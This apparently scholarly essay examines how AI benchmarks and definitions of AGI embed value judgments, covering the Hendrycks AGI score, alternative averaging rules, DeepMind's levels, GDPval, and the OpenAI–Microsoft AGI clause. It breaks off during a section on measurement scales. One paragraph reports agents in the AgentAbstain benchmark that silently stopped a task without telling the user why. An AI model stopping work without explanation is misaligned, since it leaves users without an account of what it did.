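A benchmark that claims to measure general ability can also steer research towards particular problems without anyone noticing whose interest it serves. Raji and colleagues give chess as an early example. In the 1960s, AI researchers who competed at chess concentrated on searching through long sequences of moves and neglected problems for which this method was less useful. Later, ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, helped start the boom in deep learning. Researchers traced the origin of some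 photographs in its 2011 version and found that 45 per cent of these came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. Computer vision researchers therefore spent years competing to recognise mostly Western scenes. Another team found that searching for pictures in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different images even for a word like "spice".

Companies use benchmark results in their advertising, which makes high scores worth more. When a Microsoft model overtook the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

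An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how accuracy rankings can discourage companies from using a technique that reduces errors. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models tested, but it also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, while its score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 43 to 52.

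It is harder to show that benchmarks are why models still hallucinate. The experiment shows that guessing raises scores when only accuracy counts, but not that developers train their models to guess for that reason. OpenAI released a model that, by its own figures, declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions, even though most rankings at the time gave no credit for declining. This is some evidence against benchmarks having a strong effect. Developers evidently have other goals too, such as keeping customers who dislike false answers.

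Headline numbers can also narrow a benchmark that began broad. HELM has grown to include hundreds of evaluations, but in June 2025 the leaderboard at the top of its website had only five. Its makers said they chose these five because leading models hadn't yet mastered them and because they were recent, clear, widely used and easy to reproduce. Wang and colleagues had used much the same practical criteria for SuperGLUE.

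### Which flaws are plain errors

Many researchers would say that most of these problems call for better methods, and that talk of values is a distraction. *Measuring what Matters* gives this view a good deal of support. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those about language model benchmarks. A language model removed clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the rest. The 445 benchmarks that remained exclude those companies released without peer review. Most papers had only one main reader. When a second expert read 46 of them, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

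Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model gets 82 per cent on 500 questions and another gets 80. Two equally good models with independent errors would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. Concluding from this gap alone that the first model is better would be a mistake, regardless of one's values.

At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied partly on questions that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these questions doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real life. Most of the review's eight recommendations are about method, such as checking whether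 test questions were in the training data and studying the errors that models make.

The cases in this section mostly contain both kinds of problem:

| Benchmark | What better method can fix | What still takes a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Claims that go beyond the eight tasks | Which uses of language matter most |
| Translated MMLU | Bad translations | Which countries' law and history to ask about |
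| Humanity's Last Exam | Wrong answers in the key | Whether to test what models lack or what users need |
| SimpleQA | Confusing caution with ignorance | How bad a wrong answer is |
| SWE-bench | Tests that miss bugs | How much it matters that code is easy to maintain |

Critics who object to talk of values are right that the technical problems in the middle column should usually be fixed first. Debating whether a test should cover Kenyan law is of little use while its Swahili questions are unreadable. But even if a benchmark had perfect translations, a flawless answer key and careful statistics, someone would still have to make every choice in the last column.

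Testing alternative scoring rules can show how much a benchmark's results depend on a value judgment. People who disagree about whether an error should lose 1 point or 9 can still agree that gpt-5-thinking-mini beats o4-mini on SimpleQA, because it scores higher with any penalty in that range. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a similar check for AI agents that ought to refuse a task. Some agents rightly took no action but didn't tell the user why, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Giving half credit for this hardly changed the ranking of 17 models (the correlation with the original was 0.96). Full credit changed it more (0.81), and Kimi K2.5 gained 24 points. *AgentAbstain* keeps the strict rule because an agent that silently stops "gives the user nothing to act on". Someone who cares only about preventing harm could reasonably prefer full credit.

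## AGI defined by the abilities of an educated adult

Raji and colleagues objected that nobody had derived the tasks in general benchmarks from a theory. In October 2025, 33 researchers tried to derive tasks from a theory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI with broad ability at or above a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and turns this definition into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means AGI.

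### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

The score uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of John Carroll's hierarchy of narrow skills, broad abilities and *g*. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow CHC theory to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10 per cent of the total.

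| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Continue a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
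| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a limerick after two days of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down speech recorded in a noisy place | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading a message | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

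These results are out of date. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two totals.

Starting from a theory has an advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the list of domains existed before anyone tested an AI system on it, so a developer can't quietly drop the domains in which its model is weak. It separates the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI, weight them and certify a result, which CHC theory doesn't cover.

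### Who counts as a well-educated adult

Binet left reading and writing out of his scale, but Hendrycks and colleagues give 30 per cent of the score to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, including calculus. GPT-5 got 29 of those 30 points, about half its total score, and 28 of the 70 points in the other seven domains.

The stated reason for using a human standard is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. But an adult who never learned calculus is just as good an example as one who did. Requiring education therefore needs a different reason, perhaps what people want an AGI to be able to do, and that makes it a value judgment.

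The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. In the speed domain, a system gets one point for each of ten tests on which it at least matches the average educated adult. Roughly half of educated adults fall below the average on any one test, so their mean score would be only about 5 out of 10. Full marks on the shape patterns require a score in the top tenth of the population. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not a typical graduate. They report no total for an actual person, so it is hard to tell how far GPT-5's 57 per cent was from a graduate's score.

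Many of the knowledge questions are American. The science and history tests are Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take in high school, and other example questions are about the US president and the song "White Christmas". English grammar and spelling count for 3 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues list this as a limitation. The American content probably made little difference to GPT-5's total, since popular culture is worth only 1 per cent and a system needs just two of the four history exams, so it can skip US history. A system must also score more than 80 per cent on a set of commonsense moral judgments. This requirement is more like Wechsler's item about not hitting back, because it makes moral views part of a score for knowledge.

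Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They don't apply this rule strictly, since a natural voice and smooth conversation earn 3 per cent of the score and moving a virtual mouse quickly earns 1 per cent. They also exclude the specialised economic knowledge that other definitions of AGI emphasise most.

### Equal weights

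Hendrycks and colleagues give the domains equal weights because they want to reward breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in AI. They give reasoning no extra weight, even though people who reason well about new problems tend to do well on other mental tests, because that may not hold for machines.

The second reason is a candid admission of uncertainty, but not knowing which domain matters most doesn't mean that all ten matter equally. Suppose someone thinks an assistant that forgets everything between conversations is badly defective, and so gives memory storage 30 per cent of the weight and splits the rest equally among the other nine domains. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage and averages 63.3 per cent on the other nine, so its total would be 0.7 × 63.3, or about 44 per cent.

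The division into domains also affects the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory storage and memory retrieval as two abilities, but *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a version of CHC theory in which they belong to one. Combining them into a single domain and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise GPT-5's score to 61. Keeping them separate and leaving out speed would raise it to 60.

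None of these changes, nor any other choice of weights, would put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain. The evidence of progress from 2023 to 2025 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to AGI.

The weights within the domains aren't equal. Planning, such as working out a trip to three cities with limited flights, counts for 1 per cent, a third as much as voice. "Adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, also counts for 1 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues list ARC-AGI-3 as a related test, so even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on that benchmark would be evidence for only 1 per cent of the total.

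### Averages that punish a weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the formula instead, because in an ordinary average ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory.

Fourati uses *generalized means*, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. A generalized mean raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*th root. It is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean when *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. For two scores of 90 and 10, these three means are 50, 30 and 18, so a lower *p* penalises uneven scores more.

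Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, which implies a working memory score of 50 per cent instead of the 40 in the current table. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is 16 and the harmonic mean is 0. Fourati's preferred measure, the average of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, is 24.

The 16 is not a true geometric mean. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a tiny positive number, described as a minimum detectable level of competence. The published 16 requires a floor of 0.0001 per cent. (Taken literally, with scores out of 100, the printed formula gives about 10.) No memory test could tell 0.0001 per cent from 0 or from 1, but the choice has a large effect:

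| Rule | No floor | Fourati's floor | Floor of 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Average over the range of *p* | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Fourati supports the figure of 24 per cent by comparing it with GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which are 10 or 18 per cent depending on the version. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales, and because the figures no longer match with a floor of 1 per cent.

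The choice of mean matters even when no score is zero. Fourati also lists the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The reversal depends on one benchmark, which tests understanding of computer screens. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 per cent on it and Claude scored 36.2. That result should matter to someone who wants a model to operate a computer, but probably not to someone who wants help with physics.

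### Whether facts can settle the formula

Fourati's argument for stricter averages is partly empirical. Human abilities tend to correlate, and a poor working memory can limit reasoning and learning. If abilities depend on one another in this way, researchers might be able to discover the right formula, whatever their values.

But the correlations don't show that everything fails when one ability is missing. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but scored zero for memory storage. Similarly, Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ, though he needed care for the rest of his life.

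How much a weakness matters depends on the task. Translating a letter needs little long-term memory, while running a research project for six months needs a lot. If a job needs all ten abilities, a system that completely lacks one will fail, as the geometric mean implies. The arithmetic mean better summarizes how much gets done when there are ten jobs that each need a different ability. Researchers can find out which abilities each task requires, but deciding which mixture of tasks "general" intelligence should cover is a value judgment.

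A strict geometric mean could also give a highly intelligent person an overall score of zero. Helen Keller, Binet's example of high intelligence without sight or hearing, would presumably have scored zero for visual processing, and therefore zero overall.

Reynolds offers a better way to base the weights on facts. On this account, intelligence is a *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. Their members share many traits because they have common ancestors and breed with one another. An ability should then get more weight if it is more central to the cluster, which can happen in three ways:

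- Other abilities build on it, as lasting knowledge builds on memory storage.
- Losing it damages other abilities, as poor reasoning would damage mathematics and planning.
- Improving it makes the whole system more stable, as better retrieval reduces false statements.

Researchers could test this in AI systems by weakening one ability and measuring the effect on the others. Until they do, Reynolds would base the weights mostly on how strongly each ability is associated with *g* in people, and partly on judgments about which abilities depend on which.

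Reynolds thinks a system that can't retain anything new is "missing something constitutive", but the paper's example weights, which are based on correlations in humans, give memory storage only 7 per cent. Applying them to the published table raises GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64, even though GPT-5 has this defect. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and proposes separate measures of whether abilities last from one session to the next, which would probably expose the problem.

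Better experiments would help, but people would still have to make choices about how to weight abilities. Reynolds grants that an ability can be central in one way and not in another. Few abilities build on speed, for example, but losing it would hurt performance almost everywhere, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of centrality counts. Weighting abilities by how well they hold the cluster together also makes sense only for people who care about that. An emergency dispatcher may care more about speed.

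### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, from 2023, uses several thresholds instead of a single percentage. It ranks systems by the share of skilled people they can beat over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists the main levels: a "competent" AGI beats 50 per cent of skilled people, an "expert" one beats 90 per cent and a superintelligent one beats everyone. The framework's 2025 update still put existing systems only at the "emerging" level, which is below "competent".

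The word "skilled" makes this a demanding standard. A model that translates Danish fairly well does better than nearly all adults, few of whom know any Danish, but it may do worse than most professional translators. Todd defends the choice by pointing out that employers don't hire people at random. That is a good reason for using the standard to judge whether AI can do people's jobs, but the standard is much higher than any one person's ability, because nobody is a skilled translator, accountant and chemist at once.

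*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the company's newer framework, proposes a broader reference group, made up of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high school diploma). Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability, but also to include knowledge that people usually get from formal education. Shane Legg is a co-author, and his formula with Hutter was meant to apply to any agent without favouring humans.

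Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they have ten headings, but the two lists differ:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headings on one list only | Mathematics, reading and writing, speed | Attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), social cognition |
| Result | One total, preferably with the ten scores | Ten percentiles compared with people |
| Speed | 10 per cent of the total | Measured separately, because it also depends on hardware |
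| Tools | Off in many tests, including all those of memory storage | Built-in tools normally allowed, with the same tools for people |

Some of these differences are only in where an ability appears. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, also test for an understanding of other people's beliefs, but they place it under reasoning, where it counts for 2 per cent of the total. Both teams draw on decades of research on human thinking, so that research evidently doesn't determine which ten abilities belong at the top level.

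A profile of percentiles removes the need to weight the ten headings against each other, but Burnell and colleagues still have to combine several tasks into a score for each heading, and they don't specify a formula. Their example profiles also bring back a strict rule, since they describe a system above the human median on all ten headings as able to match at least half the people in the sample. This understates the system's achievement, because few people are above the median on every heading. If the ten scores follow bell curves and each pair correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

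Burnell and colleagues show how to compare AI with people, but they illustrate their method with imaginary systems, so the framework as first published gave no results for any real one. They say good tests are scarce for attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

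### Whether a human profile suits a machine

Hendrycks and colleagues don't give reasoning extra weight because a correlation found in people may not hold in AI. The same doubt applies to their domains, which psychologists separated using correlations of the same kind. An adult who can write a good essay can nearly always count the letters in a word. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for letter tasks such as counting the r's in "raspberry", because it processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Its score of 6 out of 10 for reading and writing doesn't show this combination, which hardly any literate person would have.

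A different problem with a scale based on AI models is that it can miss abilities its benchmarks don't test. Krakauer built such a scale from five benchmarks, with the weakest of 19 models at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-4 scores 58, about twice its score on the human scale. But the benchmarks cover only knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so the scale can't show that GPT-4 lacked long-term memory and couldn't hear. A human profile helps find such gaps, because people notice when a machine lacks an ability they have.

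Defining AGI by an educated adult's abilities makes it easier to notice abilities that AI lacks than abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems can sense distance with lasers and generate images directly, and they expect future systems to have abilities that don't fit their list. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3 per cent of their AGI score to generating images and video, although people need tools to do this well, because they consider the ability critical to general intelligence "in the modern era". This is a judgment about which abilities are worth having now, since no theory of the human mind requires a person to be able to produce a video.

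The two teams also disagree about how to score a machine that reaches a human result in a different way. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as putting weeks of text into a model's working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. They argue that this is inefficient and fails over long periods, a claim researchers can check. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test what a system can do rather than how it does it, though they admit that a test no longer measures what a model remembers if the model can search the web. The two teams would therefore give different scores to an assistant that reads its own notes on a user before every conversation.

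## AGI defined by economic value, and who may declare it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention memory, reasoning or any other mental ability, so it avoids the dispute over which abilities belong to intelligence. Whether an assistant remembers its customers or reads its own notes about them doesn't matter, as long as the work gets done. But somebody still has to decide which work counts and when a system has outperformed people at it, and for years part of a contract worth billions of dollars depended on that decision.

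### What "most economically valuable work" leaves open

To find out what "most" work is, someone has to add up different kinds of work. Suppose a town has 60 care workers, each working 25 hours a week for $16 an hour, and 40 programmers, each working 40 hours a week for $60 an hour. An official list divides care work into 20 kinds of task and programming into 10. Families in the town also do 2,000 hours of unpaid care a week. An AI system outperforms people at every programming task but at no care task.

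| Way of counting | Share of the work that AI does better |
|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 33% |
| Jobs | 40% |
| Paid hours | 52% |
| Wages | 80% |
| All hours, including unpaid care | 31% |

The system is AGI only if "most" refers to wages or paid hours. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests wages, but unpaid care has economic value too, since families would have to pay someone else to do it if they stopped. Valuing this care at $16 an hour lowers the wage share from 80 to 63 per cent.

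Wages also change in response to AI. If the system drives programmers' pay down to $10 an hour and nothing else changes, programming falls from 80 to 40 per cent of the town's wages. The system then no longer counts as AGI, although it can still do everything it did before. Some forecasters avoid this problem by using the economy of a fixed year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a threshold of being able to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers do so.

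"Outperform humans" is no clearer, because the humans could be average workers or the best in their field, and a system could outperform them by doing better work or by doing equally good work for less money. OpenAI's wording has also varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", which seems to require less independence. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI without mentioning work, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

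Still, there are good reasons to define AGI by its economic effects. Anyone can look up wages, which result from the decisions of millions of employers and customers, so no researcher has to choose the weights. For a government that needs to prepare for unemployment, a forecast about jobs is also more useful than a machine's score on a shape-rotation test. The main objection in *Definitional alignment* is that economic value isn't a mental property. A company may replace a translator with a worse but much cheaper program, and a system may understand things that nobody pays anyone to understand.

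That objection is right about intelligence, but it gives a labour ministry no reason to count something other than economic value. The ministry's choice would still involve a value judgment, because wages depend partly on how much money customers have. A nurse in a poor country may earn a tenth as much as one in a rich country for the same work.

### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, turned part of this idea into a benchmark. The team, at OpenAI, chose the work in three steps:

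1. It took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces for sale or through its government.
2. In each sector it looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted each occupation's tasks into digital and non-digital ones. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, with more weight for the important and frequent ones.
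3. For each of the resulting 44 occupations, professionals wrote 30 tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took them about seven hours.

For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, another expert in the same occupation compared a model's result with a professional's, without being told which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In a later update, the best model did so in about 74 per cent.

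These figures count ties as successes. A model that won 30 comparisons, tied 20 and lost 50 would score 50 per cent, although it lost more often than it won. The Charter's definition requires AI to "outperform" people, so counting only wins would be closer to it. The public leaderboard gives both figures, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. They often considered style and layout as well as accuracy. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so which is better depends partly on how much a client cares about appearance.

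Whether GPT-5 outperformed the professionals also depends on what "outperform" means. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as they did. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to check a result, compared with 404 minutes to do the task alone, and had to redo the task if the result wasn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times as fast once checking and redoing were included. The older GPT-4o produced results even faster, but they were so often poor that using it slowed the experts down.

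GDPval covers what Patwardhan and colleagues call a limited first selection of knowledge work. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When the researchers shortened them to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it had trouble working out what the tasks required.

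The 5 per cent rule excludes farming, which accounts for about 1 per cent of US GDP. That figure is low partly because food is cheap and plentiful, and it is a poor measure of how well people could manage without farmers. GDP also leaves out most unpaid care, such as a parent looking after their own child at home, but includes paid care of a neighbour's child.

Even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't meet the Charter's definition, because the 44 occupations it covers earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages. Although wages helped determine which occupations were included, all 44 count equally in the score.

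Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think selecting work by its share of GDP is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where companies can make good use of the most capable models. Their benchmark, *GDPx*, covers 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent at its launch in November 2026. This choice of fields is sensible for an investor but poor for a government that wants to know how many of its clerks will need new jobs. In GDPx, valuable work is work that is valuable to AI companies and their customers, whereas GDPval uses value in today's American economy.

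### The Microsoft contract

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 in return for rights to its technology. Under a clause in their agreement, these rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pieced together how the terms changed. *Definitional alignment* adds who reportedly had the first decision on whether AGI had been achieved.

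| Date | Condition for AGI | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None published, apart from the Charter's definition | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, but only once such profits were within reach |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, confirmed by experts | OpenAI and an independent panel together |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody, because the terms run to fixed dates |

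The early arrangement gave OpenAI a great deal of power, because it could have ended its partner's rights by calling its own product AGI, a vague term. The $100 billion profit threshold, which The Information reported in December 2024, took much of that power away. That amount was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The threshold therefore measured whether the investors had earned enough, which has little to do with how capable a machine is. Apple makes roughly that much profit in a year, mostly from phones, while a system that could do nearly every job might earn its owner very little if competitors sold equally good ones.

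Still, the two companies needed a condition that a court could apply rather than a theory of intelligence, and a sum of money is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work". The reported wording was less exact than it looks, though, because it required the *ability* to generate the profits, which somebody would have had to judge from a forecast.

Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, it would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Confirmation would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It could also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from confirmation, but OpenAI still controlled the timing because the panel could only respond to a declaration. In the announcement,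 OpenAI didn't explain who would choose the experts or what definition they would use. In February 2026, the two companies said the contractual definition was unchanged, but they had never published it.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the condition without having settled what AGI was. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break the existing contract.

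### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, calling it AGI no longer had any effect on the contract. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer tied to a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and calls AGI a marketing term. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman also left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, adding "I think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, then said "AGI has arrived".

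Both men's companies profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make them wrong. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, such as these:

- Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person.
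- The Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.
- The Nilsson employment test, which is close to the Charter's definition because it asks how much of people's paid work machines can do.
- A set of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer and 41.4 per cent on one of automating business processes. Nobody had tested it directly for several other proposed abilities. The AGI Society also warns against adding together what different systems can do. For example, OpenAI says its proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalize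 and check it.

There was little evidence on whether Astra met the Charter's own standard. The news site EconoTimes noted in October that OpenAI's announcement included no GDPval score for Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran its own version of GDPval and placed Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44 per cent of comparisons between the two. Astra took fewer steps on each task. On a test of office projects that take people several weeks, however, it gained about 90 points. These results make it hard to argue that Astra crossed an economic threshold that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, though they don't suggest that Astra was worse at work overall.

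Tests of newer models haven't settled the question. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research group's work is a small sample of the economy, so this result is weak evidence about "most" work in either direction.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in Scientific American, reports that some of the researchers who made the term "AGI" popular also disagreed with the announcements. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people after reading far less than they do. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks instead that AGI arrived years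 ago with the first large language models, which he considers general even though they were not yet very good.

These objections mostly concern the definition rather than Astra's abilities. Bach's standard is efficiency in learning, much like Chollet's, and Agüera y Arcas separates breadth from skill. Goertzel's remark about speed wouldn't count against Astra under the Charter's definition, since an employer would usually welcome a worker who did the same job in a tenth of the time.

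### Opposite verdicts on the same system

*Definitional alignment*, which J. E. Aguilera Briones published in June 2026, examines this kind of disagreement systematically. It rates definitions by whether they:

- lead to a test whose result competent people would agree on
- require breadth
- make clear whether the system must act autonomously
- specify the standard of comparison
- keep the same meaning over time.

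It separately records who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rules. The Charter's definition gets a middling rating on all five.

Aguilera Briones then takes the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he gets different verdicts from different definitions:

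| AGI means | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| Replacing people in most work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Reaching "competent" on Google DeepMind's levels | No |
| Matching an educated adult in every domain | No, mainly because of memory |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No |

Definitions of AGI that differ on whether memory is required can both use an educated adult as the standard. One compares the system with the adult on selected tasks, and the other compares them across the whole range of abilities. A speaker can therefore apply the easier test from the first definition while claiming the impressive name from the second.

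Some of these verdicts can change as AI improves. The last one rested on low ARC-AGI-2 scores in 2025, and models have improved enormously since then. But no test result can determine which row of the table should count. The ratings are also open to dispute, because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and he acknowledges that others might score them differently.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a good case that "AGI" can still be a useful term. He compares it to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know where the Bay Area begins, because every reasonable boundary lies to the west. The passengers start arguing about whether they have arrived only near the end. On this view, the disputes of September 2026 are to be expected as AI approaches a vaguely defined goal, and all five definitions in the table could have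 been useful guides for most of the way there.

Irving's comparison fits the early progress well. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, so nobody had to choose a definition to see which was closer to AGI. The comparison fits less well when different definitions require different work, just as drivers from New York to San Francisco and Los Angeles can both head west but must eventually take different roads. Robots that can lift patients and lay bricks are necessary if the goal is for AI to do most paid work, but not if the goal is a brilliant mathematician.

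A vague boundary for AGI also makes it unclear when a promise tied to it takes effect. The Microsoft contract no longer contains such a promise, but OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Two companies could agree completely about what the rival's models can do and still disagree about whether the promise applies.

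## What these choices do to claims about AI progress

In Irving's comparison, every passenger can tell that the car is getting closer to San Francisco. They also know how far they drove each day, because a mile is the same length in Nevada as in Ohio. Claims about AI progress are often about distance or speed too, such as the claim that a new model is a huge step forward or that progress is accelerating. But AI capability has no agreed unit like the mile, so these claims need more support than the claim that one model is better than another.

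### Order, distance and ratio

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, which don't show whether the runner-up was a second or an hour behind. On an *interval scale*, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. "Twice as much" requires a *ratio scale*, such as length or weight, which also has a true zero, meaning none of the thing measured.

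| Claim about AI | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "This model is better than the last one" | An order |
| "This was a much bigger step than the last one", "Progress is accelerating" | An interval scale |
| "This model is twice as capable", "Capability is growing exponentially" | A ratio scale |

A test score is on a ratio scale when it only counts right answers, but using it to measure the ability behind those answers causes problems. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the three models score 50, 80 and 95 per cent on the same test.

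| Way of expressing the scores | First step | Second step | Progress seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage right | Up 30 points | Up 15 points | Slowing down |
| Percentage wrong | Divided by 2.5 | Divided by 4 | Speeding up |
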